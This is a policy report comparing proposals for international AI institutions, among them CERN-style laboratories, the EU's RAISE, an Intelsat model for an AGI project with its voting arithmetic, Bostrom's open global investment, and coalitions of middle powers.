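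Ho and colleagues see two problems. Access to a model does little for a country without the training, infrastructure and local businesses to use it, so the money might do more good in other development projects. The Collaborative could also spread dangerous technology, because a general-purpose model powerful enough to repair a country's computer systems could help someone attack them. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways, or admitting only those that accept safety rules, either of which would make the Collaborative safer but less universal.

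Open-weight models have weakened the case for this design since 2023, because a Collaborative that distributed slightly older models would now add very little. It could still help by paying for computers and engineers in countries that have the weights but lack the hardware to run them.

The AI Safety Project would be closer to CERN. It would bring leading researchers together, give them compute and engineers, and publish what they learned about safety. CERN owns the accelerator its physicists use, but the Project would need companies' permission to study their models, and a researcher with deep access might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce them. Ho and colleagues point out that much testing can be done without the weights, and that studying a model's inner mechanisms requires the weights but not the newest model. Open-weight models make that kind of research easier than it was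 when they wrote.

The Project might also draw safety specialists away from the companies whose models most need their attention. Ho and colleagues propose offering them joint posts. That could work, but the Project is meant to be independent, and some of its staff would then also work for the companies it studies.

### What the EU has built

The European Union has launched its own version of the idea, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described it as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". The pilot began on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025). CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* mentions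 another €600 million for access to AI gigafactories, the largest computing centres the EU plans. Together, these sums equal about 2 per cent of the budget Juijn and colleagues proposed.

A year later, in October 2026, RAISE opened three websites that bring together information, resources and communities for scientists who use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and four other organisations had made the first commitments under a scheme to donate models, computing time, data or training. Under the same scheme, CERN is working with Mistral on what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics.

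Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They see nothing of CERN in its initiatives, which have no treaty and no central site where scientists from many countries work together. They are right, and the reliance on gifts from Google DeepMind and Nvidia makes RAISE even less like CERN. The nickname is misleading, but RAISE is a reasonable programme of shared compute and grants, because a biologist can get computing time for a project without a treaty.

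Two later projects come closer to building frontier AI. In June 2026 the Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). On 2 December that year, seven countries launched a joint laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture with over €1 billion in initial funding, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The lab resembles the non-profit initiative that France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in early 2026, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed.

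Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, adds that the laboratory will be open and non-profit, will explore new designs such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million hours of chip time a year. The laboratory therefore follows the advice to try neglected approaches, but its chip time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, about a thirty-fifth of the 400,000 that the plan from Brussels called for.

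### A counterweight or a larger nationalism

Europe's official reasons for building frontier AI sound like a national agenda on a continental scale. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* lists the European Union's competitiveness, sovereignty and security as the aims of its frontier initiative. Petropoulos and colleagues also openly want an international institution that advances European goals. Here is how CERN, their plan and RAISE compare on the four questions.

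| | CERN | The Brussels plan | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Member states, with equal votes | Member states, with votes partly weighted by investment | The European Commission |
| Who pays and owns? | Member states, almost entirely | The EU, member states and companies | The EU, with donations from companies |
| Who gets the results? | Everyone | Everyone at first, then licensees and members | Mainly researchers in Europe |
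| Whose law can stop it? | No single member's in the ordinary way, because of its immunities | EU law | EU law |

CERN's origins are a reason not to be quick to dismiss the Brussels plan as nationalism. Its founders also wanted to keep their scientists and regain their standing, and Hoos and Irgens think that sovereignty was part of the purpose. CERN was useful to the rest of the world because its treaty obliged it to share its results, whatever its members hoped to gain. In 1993 it made the software of the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented, free for anyone to use.

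The Brussels plan has a weaker rule. The laboratory would release its early models openly, as Switzerland has done with its public model Apertus. Once models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to selected companies, and in extreme cases it would keep the weights and sell access. There are good safety reasons for this, but outsiders would get the least from the laboratory's most important models. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki go further and suggest that members receive dividends from commercial models, like shareholders.

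Hogarth would probably have called this AI patriotism. More than 27 countries would share control, which is an improvement on control by one, and Europe would depend less on decisions taken in Washington. People in Kenya or Indonesia would have another supplier and could read the published safety research, but they would have no vote, so for them the laboratory would be a friendlier great power's project rather than an international one.

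A few changes to the rules would make the laboratory more of a counterweight. The founding agreement could require it to share all its safety findings with every country, except findings that would help an attacker. The agreement could also reserve some computing time for researchers from non-member countries and charge poor countries according to their income, as CERN charges its members. None of this would require Europe to give away its most advanced model.

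### What physics had that AI lacks

CERN's members could share their results freely because particle physics produces nothing that a company can sell directly. The discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, gave no country's industry an advantage over another's. A frontier model can be sold as soon as it is finished, so a joint AI laboratory would have to settle who owns it, which firms may sell it and how to divide the income. This is why the Brussels plan needs licences and dividends, while CERN relies mostly on publication.

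States also gave up little by accepting the treaty's ban on military work, because high-energy physics has little use in war. The Brussels plan includes cybersecurity research, and limits access to sensitive programmes by separating them from open ones. A joint AI laboratory could refuse defence contracts, but a ministry could still put its openly released models to military use. Politics has affected CERN too, which ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

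CERN also had no commercial rivals, so it didn't have to outbid companies for physicists, and it could take well over a decade to build the Large Hadron Collider without anyone overtaking it. The Brussels plan allows €500,000 a year per employee but would still struggle to match the offers that top AI researchers get. The original reason for pooling money also applies only partly to AI. CERN was founded for research "on a scale beyond the means of any single country", as Chatham House puts it, but several companies can already afford more AI chips than a European consortium is likely to buy.

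The comparison with CERN fits safety research best. Such research seldom yields a product, and its sponsors often gain when rivals use the results, because an accident in someone else's data centre could hurt them too. A joint laboratory would still have to withhold findings that attackers could use as instructions. The comparison is much less useful for frontier models. Wright warns that a familiar name can give a false sense that somebody already knows how to run the institution, and that warning applies to a laboratory building such models.

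### Whether a treaty should come first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects a joint laboratory on the grounds that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, and much less from a lack of research. A laboratory that politicians might fund would be one more developer trying to catch up. A joint project that made the leading companies pause and merge would help, but their chief executives are unlikely to agree to it. The paper therefore recommends that governments first agree on red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, and then create a body like the IAEA to check compliance.

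There is some support for the essay's view. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for an international body modelled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for red lines with enforcement. The essay's historical argument is less secure. Governments did agree to protect the ozone layer before they worked out detailed controls, but in the nuclear case the agency came first. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which gave its inspectors much of their present work.

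A treaty would also need political will, and the lack of it is the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft of such a treaty, concedes that nobody will put it into practice right away. It also concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that verification might leak secrets. The United States and China would both have to accept those drawbacks, while seven European countries could found a laboratory without asking either.

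Supporters can reply that a laboratory would help to create the missing will. Ho and colleagues suggest offering the Collaborative's technology only to countries that join a system of safety rules. The Future of Life Institute describes a plan that pairs a laboratory with a monitoring agency. Countries could import large numbers of AI chips only if they accepted checks on how the chips were used, and the laboratory would share its models under the agency's supervision.

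This answer depends on the reward being valuable enough. A country will not open its data centres to inspectors in return for a model no better than one it can download, and a laboratory with 11,400 chips is unlikely to offer much more. Chips would be a stronger inducement, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply. The answer works better for a safety laboratory, which does not need to be ahead of anyone. Inspectors will have to know how to test frontier models, and a joint laboratory could train them and develop their methods while diplomats are still negotiating the limits.

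## Shared ownership with the leading state

A joint laboratory without the United States has little to offer other countries, because American companies build most of the leading models. But a government that is ahead has no obvious reason to share. Some proposals therefore let the leading state keep most of the control if it accepts limits on a few important decisions. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications network, operated on those terms.

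### Intelsat

In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to build and own a satellite communications network together. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, known as its quota, and in return owned the same percentage of the satellites and cast the same percentage of the votes on the governing committee. The American member was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up two years earlier. COMSAT also managed the system for the other members.

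Negotiators based Intelsat's quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the opening American share as 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5 per cent, but these figures are inconsistent. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so a share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9 per cent, just short of a majority. The 60.1 is probably a transposition of 61.0, the American quota given in the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). A quota of 61.0 per cent could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent, and it makes the 19 original quotas add up to 100.

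COMSAT could win any ordinary vote alone, but a meeting could not start without members who held another 8.5 votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including choosing a type of satellite, approving a main budget heading and placing a contract worth over $500,000, required a total at least 12.5 votes above the largest member's vote. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so these decisions needed support from both the United States and other members.

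If the committee had not reached a decision after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 votes for some matters, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. The Americans had insisted on bringing those three into the talks to balance the Europeans. With 30.5 votes, the Europeans could at first delay such a decision for 60 days but not block it. In practice, members settled most questions unanimously.

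Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The 1964 treaty was interim and committed the members to negotiate a permanent successor. They aimed to have the new agreement in force by January 1970, but it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables also took business from it, and governments privatised it in 2001.

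### Why the United States shared

The United States did not need its partners' money or technology. COMSAT's share sale in June 1964 raised $200 million, which matched the treaty's estimate of the full cost of designing and building the system. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. According to Forethought, Washington committed to sharing before it had consulted any other country or had a serious plan for how the project would work.

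The main American motive was rivalry with the Soviet Union. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. A worldwide satellite network was one of the ideas he accepted. The United States was ahead in communications satellites, and officials wanted developing countries to get their television and telephone links from an American-led system. Imposing one on them would have undermined that goal. Under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, reprinted in *COMSAT at 10*, the United States was to build the system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" and in line with "national objectives".

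The US government also had a domestic reason to set up COMSAT and Intelsat. AT&T, which handled almost all of America's international calls, was planning its own network of medium-altitude satellites. These needed expensive ground stations, and most of the traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poor countries. Through COMSAT and Intelsat, the government could push for satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which work with much simpler ground stations. Other countries also had some leverage, because the ground stations would stand on their soil and each country had an equal vote in the body that allocated radio frequencies.

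Intelsat shows that AI nationalism, as Hogarth described it, can coexist with an international body. A government seeking national power may share a technology if sharing it brings more influence than keeping it. The United States has a similar motive today but less bargaining power. Intelsat's Soviet rival, Intersputnik, appeared only in 1971 and stayed small, whereas China already offers near-frontier models that anyone can download. The United States therefore has more reason to seek other countries as partners, but they have less reason to accept a junior role.

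The American government also had more control over satellites than it has over AI. It had paid for much of the early technology and owned every American rocket, and from 1965 a White House directive forbade launching communications satellites outside Intelsat. By contrast, private companies own almost all AI chips. Intelsat could also remain a commercial service because armed forces built separate, classified satellites, whereas a bank and an army can use the same AI model.

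### Intelsat for AGI

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) adapts the 1964 arrangement to AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He calls the proposal work in progress, does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, and is sure that many of the details are wrong.

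Nine democracies would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is at least as important to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Any country could buy a stake later, and so could large companies.

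The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the project's limit on training and do not attack its members. Half of that 10 per cent would be split equally among these countries and half in proportion to their population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, though companies would have no vote.

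Reserving a tenth of the equity for the world would give each country only a small share, since there are more than 190 of them. If all were in good standing, Kenya would get about 0.06 per cent and India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get a little over 0.9 per cent. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy more equity to get one.

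The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The founders would share off-switches and hold separate pieces of the encrypted weights. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would get cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

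Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. But the draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in the version on the website of Forethought, MacAskill's research group, would let a member exceed 10²⁷ operations if the project approved and could verify that the new model could not automate AI research. The 10²⁷ limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and reaching it in a month would take about a million H100 chips.

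The ban is the plan's main advantage over a joint laboratory of smaller countries, because it would take the members' own frontier laboratories out of the race, though China would still be racing unless it joined.

### Counting the votes

MacAskill wants the United States to make most decisions alone but to need partners for major ones. In his summary, a major decision requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote. The omission matters because the American share of the vote depends on who holds the other equity and whether they may vote with it.

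| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 67% |
| Founders' and reserved equity, before any sales (77 points) | 67.5% | 87% |
| All except 22 points that companies have bought (78 points) | 66.7% | 86% |
| Founders' equity only (67 points) | 78% | 100% |

If all the equity carries voting rights, the United States faces real limits. The nine founders together only just pass the two-thirds threshold, so if the smaller founders held equal stakes, any one of them could block a decision unless countries outside the founding group made up the difference. In the other three cases, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself.

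The second case could apply on the project's first day, because MacAskill would sell the outside equity in stages. Until other countries had bought more than one percentage point of it, the United States could release a model's weights, or even amend the treaty, against the wishes of every other member. If the reserved equity carried no votes either, the United States would start with 78 per cent of the votes. The draft also does not limit how much one newcomer may buy. If China bought all 23 points, it and the United States would together hold 75 per cent and could overrule the eight smaller founders.

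The founders' count would prevent all of this. The United States would need five other founders for any major decision, and four of the smaller founders could block one. MacAskill evidently intended this check, and a final treaty should include it. Intelsat's negotiators had instead required a margin above the largest member's vote, so the United States could never meet the threshold alone, however large its share became.

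The partners' influence also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft's list includes choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it learns, deploying a model and enforcing the treaty. It leaves out the budget, which was on Intelsat's list, and the size and timing of training runs. A safety policy, which would need two-thirds approval, might cover some of these. If it doesn't, the United States could set the pace of development without the agreement of partners who joined because they feared a race.

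### The alternatives to a joint project

MacAskill compares an international project, especially one led by democracies, with three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits on any single country's power, more legitimacy, formal sharing of benefits, perhaps a bigger lead | More bureaucracy, harder to keep secrets |
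| Private companies under regulation | Probably a single developer, so less racing and more time for safety; better security | More concentrated power, less innovation |
| A UN-led project | More feasible, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, less likely to include China |

The case against a purely American project is the strongest of the three. Eight foreign governments with a veto over deployment would make it much harder for one president to use AGI to seize power. MacAskill points out that each would demand safeguards out of fear for its own position. He is probably also right about the UN, whose new AI bodies can't bind anyone.

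The comparison with private companies is much closer, because merging the developers also removes the protection of competition. If the plan worked, a Kenyan business would have only one supplier of frontier AI, which the United States would mostly control, and Kenya's 0.06 per cent share would be poor compensation.

MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project, but says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely than before that AI which improves its own software will speed up progress less than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. He thinks the US would be most willing to join if its leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but that they will more likely see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction would be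 sharing the cost, which he says could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade.

### Open global investment

Ownership can cross borders without a treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that people and states all over the world should buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, roughly meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy, jobs and national security. Bostrom, a philosopher, developed the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* with two other researchers.

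In one version, a single American company leads the field. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival countries, may buy its shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20 per cent. Some shares carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, and the company may sell those with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government regulates the company and can stop a dangerous product, but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Another version keeps several competing companies. This is close to the present situation. Bostrom counts that as a strength because nobody has to wait for a treaty or find hundreds of billions in public money.

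He also argues that open investment would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 across the world's population. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

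This comparison treats nationalisation fairly by assuming that every American would have an equal stake, but both scores are close to the maximum. Someone with no savings gets nothing directly under either plan. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and hopes that governments, charities and religious organisations will buy shares on their behalf. Taxes on the company's profits would go mainly to its home country, which he concedes gives other countries a reason to prefer something like Intelsat.

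Foreign shareholding might also make the race less intense, because a country that owns part of its rival's leading company loses less if that company wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, giving the loser a share encourages restraint. But countries compete for more than profits. China could own a fifth of an American company and still fear the weapons that the company's models might help to design. Bostrom expects rivals to continue their own projects for this reason, perhaps with less urgency.

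The present trend is against his model. Beijing forced Meta to give up Manus, and American officials can already block foreign stakes in sensitive companies or restrict the votes that come with them. *open global investment comparisons and criticisms* sorts the objections to the model into three groups: it won't work, it won't do enough even if it does, and it will have bad side effects. He replies that critics should compare it with other plans that have a realistic chance, and that he means it only for the period before superintelligence.

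### What a share buys

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave ordinary investors a chance to own part of a leading AI developer, but not to control it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company's filing created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. Those shares carry one vote each, but Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explains that the seven founders have 50.1 per cent of the voting power through a single special share. If the remaining votes were divided in proportion to ownership, a country that owned a fifth of the company would have about a tenth of the vote and could not outvote the founders.

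Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. He notes that with the employees' support they can even overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that is supposed to protect the company's public mission. A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that it stops a hostile government or an impatient fund from buying control. Bostrom himself suggests special share classes to protect a company's mission. But open investment can't fully provide both this protection and real influence for foreign shareholders, because the more securely the founders hold the company, the less those shareholders' votes count.

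Shareholders do receive part of any profits, which could matter to a country whose workers lose their jobs to AI. A listed company also has to publish its accounts and risks, although anyone can read those without buying a share. If the company is a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit, Bostrom thinks foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. These rights do not include access to the company's models.

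Some investors have influence beyond their votes. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, and both investors have offered it finance. A supplier that can withhold equipment probably has more influence than a pension fund with the same number of shares. Zinner adds that Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale. Bostrom seems right that private investors can pay for frontier AI, which makes cost-sharing a weaker reason for Washington to join MacAskill's project.

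### When the leader loses interest

Intelsat's limits on the United States grew stronger over the organisation's first decade, as Washington had expected. The United States wanted to choose the type of satellite and get the system working quickly, and in exchange for early control it promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller. The bargain held while the United States still wanted the goodwill that Intelsat brought. After the Cold War, Washington cared much less about serving poor countries through a shared system, and cheaper competitors had drawn other rich members away too.

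MacAskill's treaty would also be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If the project succeeded, the final negotiation might begin when the leading state was at its strongest. The most obvious arrangement, according to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, would give the project's governing board ultimate authority, and so control of its AI. A government with a majority on that board would have little reason to accept a 40 per cent cap. Smaller members would do better to settle the permanent votes before the project starts, or at least to set a date for the talks that does not depend on AGI.

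They would also need a way to hold the leader to the agreement. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to let allies switch off its data centres, and suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy them if others break the rules. That might deter a breach early on, when the project needs every chip it has, but it would leave the American half running.

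Open investment depends less on the leading state's continued enthusiasm. Foreigners would keep their shares under an unfriendly president unless the government seized them, and Bostrom counts on wealthy and influential investors, in America and abroad, to oppose that. But a government can direct a company without owning any of it. Bostrom's example is the American defence industry, where officials control exports, decide who gets security clearances and can make a company fill their orders first. An AI company under similar rules could keep paying dividends to a shareholder in Nairobi after the American government had forbidden it to sell its best models in Kenya.

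## Coalitions of smaller countries

Governments that do not want to rely on US goodwill can work with one another. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. Pearls and Irritations' *Middle-power diplomacy* quotes his warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". In AI, the middle powers are the countries other than the United States and China whose wealth, talent or position in the supply chain lets them affect how the technology develops.

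Hogarth's case for AI patriotism also begins with a seat at the table. It has three steps.

1. Smaller countries that build up their own AI strength gain a say in how the world develops and shares AI.
2. When more countries have a say, no single state can set the terms.
3. National efforts by smaller countries therefore move AI towards becoming a global public good.

### Testing the three steps

There is good evidence that middle powers can influence how others handle AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals offering about $10 million in grants, gives three examples. The EU passed the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, Britain pioneered the AI safety institute, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. None of them needed a domestic company at the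 frontier of AI to do this. The EU had a large market, Britain had expert staff, and Singapore could talk to both the Americans and the Chinese.

Building models seems to help less. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), South Korea produced eight of the world's notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Yet the country's main grouping for AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which the United States convened.

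The second step fails if the new members side with the leading state, as Washington hoped Canada, Australia and Japan would do in Intelsat. A country can also use its strength to get closer to a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Chatham House calls this a strategic choice rather than a surrender. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but that nobody should see this as weakening its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

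Washington may also make governments choose between its own initiatives and rival ones. In a draft letter described by Brookings, the State Department tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter.

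The third step is the weakest. If Japan, Canada and France each owned a closed frontier model, a business in Nairobi could choose between suppliers in five countries instead of two. It would probably get better terms, but this would be competition rather than a public good. National projects can produce public goods, such as Switzerland's open model Apertus. Developers that trail the frontier also have a commercial reason to share, since few customers will pay much for a second-best model. That reason weakens as they catch up, so Hogarth must also assume that countries will keep sharing once they have something valuable to sell.

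### The gap in compute and money

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for all other countries. Even if every country except the US and China pooled all its AI chips, they would have less compute than China.

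The gap in spending is just as wide. Brookings reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories with up to €10 billion in public money, and it hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. The total, about $35 billion, is a twentieth of what those five companies expect to spend in 2026, and the first gigafactories will not open until about mid-2028.

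The Paris Peace Forum still thinks that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by pooling compute, talent and data. This is possible in principle, because one laboratory needs only a fraction of the world's chips. But businesses and universities already use most of the chips in these countries, so a coalition would have to take chips from them or buy millions more.

### What middle powers hold

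Middle powers are strongest in the industries that supply frontier developers. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as well as wafers, optics and the fast memory that AI chips need.

| Asset | How its holders could use it | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and memory | Threaten to withhold supplies | Lost sales, American retaliation, and fewer AI chips for everyone, themselves included |
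| Capital and public purchasing | Fund and buy from suppliers that accept their conditions | Dearer or weaker products, and disputes over trade rules |
| Access to a large market | Require safety measures from anyone who sells there | Some products arrive late or never |
| Electricity and building land | Host data centres in return for guaranteed access to models | Strain on power grids and household bills |
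| Researchers and testing bodies | Offer expertise that companies and governments want | Little money, but researchers can leave and companies can refuse access |
| Neutral ground | Host talks and provide inspectors | They must avoid taking sides |

Experts disagree most about the first row. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) imagines a group of middle powers building a frontier laboratory and proposes a "coercion shield" to protect it. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the group would restrict exports of chip-making machines and raw materials. The threat would work mainly through Nvidia, which could not make its chips without these supplies and would lobby Washington to let sales continue. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because it would use the countries' best leverage on a single project.

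Brookings advises middle powers against ever using these positions to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will restrain both sides without threats. This is the better advice for ordinary times. American export rules already reach some foreign equipment that contains American technology, so middle powers do not fully control the supplies they would threaten to withhold. A country that made such a threat would also find it hard to present itself as a neutral inspector afterwards.

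Countries can also use their leverage only for themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that British AI infrastructure companies such as Fractile and OLIX could give Britain something to offer the United States. Trading this for access to American models would be sensible for Britain, but it would not help other countries, such as Kenya. It could even weaken a coalition, because a member with its own deal has less reason to support the others.

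### Sharing only what needs scale

The Brookings plan, published in September 2026, is the most detailed case for a limited coalition. Under this approach, which Brookings calls modular sovereignty, members would pool what needs scale, including large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets. Companies and governments in each country would then build their own applications on this shared base. The aim is to give members enough choice that nobody can dictate terms to them, rather than to match the United States or China.

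The coalition would concentrate on AI for places such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Buyers there may care more about whose law governs the supplier than about price. The coalition would not win this market on price, because China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan.

Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that existing European and national programmes can provide only tens of billions. Joint borrowing would help, but all EU members would have to agree to it and it might face lawsuits. Brookings therefore relies heavily on public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so spending 1 per cent of that with the coalition's suppliers would give them €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer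 for the gigafactories. But most of that would pay for working hospital or railway systems, leaving much less for training models.

The coalition is only a proposal. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project that has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is building models for robots and factories. Noetra is a national project for now. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so although the coalition is meant to reduce dependence, its first joint venture would run on American hardware.

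### Canada, Europe and Britain

Carney's initiative has produced an Alliance for the Future between Canada and the EU, launched at a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says Canada has joined the EU's supercomputing partnership, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Canada and the EU also concluded a digital trade agreement. They still have to negotiate Canada's entry into the next round of Horizon Europe and decide what Canada's planned status as the EU's first associate member will mean.

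In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promise to work together on AI infrastructure, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", data and models, but they do not set out a plan to build any particular model. Shortly before the summit, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposed a larger AI alliance that would also include countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each member would keep enough computing power and expertise to run essential services alone if the alliance collapsed. This would make joining safer, but paying for both national and shared systems would reduce the savings from cooperation.

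Britain has a diplomatic opportunity but no comparable agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them do so. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027, which will let it choose what the group discusses but not force other members to agree. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) suggests that Britain could use this position to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but only with American and Chinese support. Both countries belong to the G20, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, so Britain would have a broader audience than the Paris Call did.

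### An Airbus for AI

European governments started Airbus in the late 1960s because their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers do the same for AI models. Each country would choose a company or public laboratory, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN, to join a shared Public AI Company. This company would handle the most expensive stage of training, pool compute and sell access under one brand. National members would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

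Tan and colleagues argue that the market supplies too little of this kind of AI, because a model benefits many people who never pay its developer. They also think national champions are too small to succeed alone. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent in France, its home country.

Tan and colleagues propose starting with ten people from two laboratories, who would spend three months improving existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing time. That could test whether the laboratories work well together, but not whether they could build a frontier model. To limit political interference, the plan would give no country a permanent share of the work and would close the company if it missed its targets.

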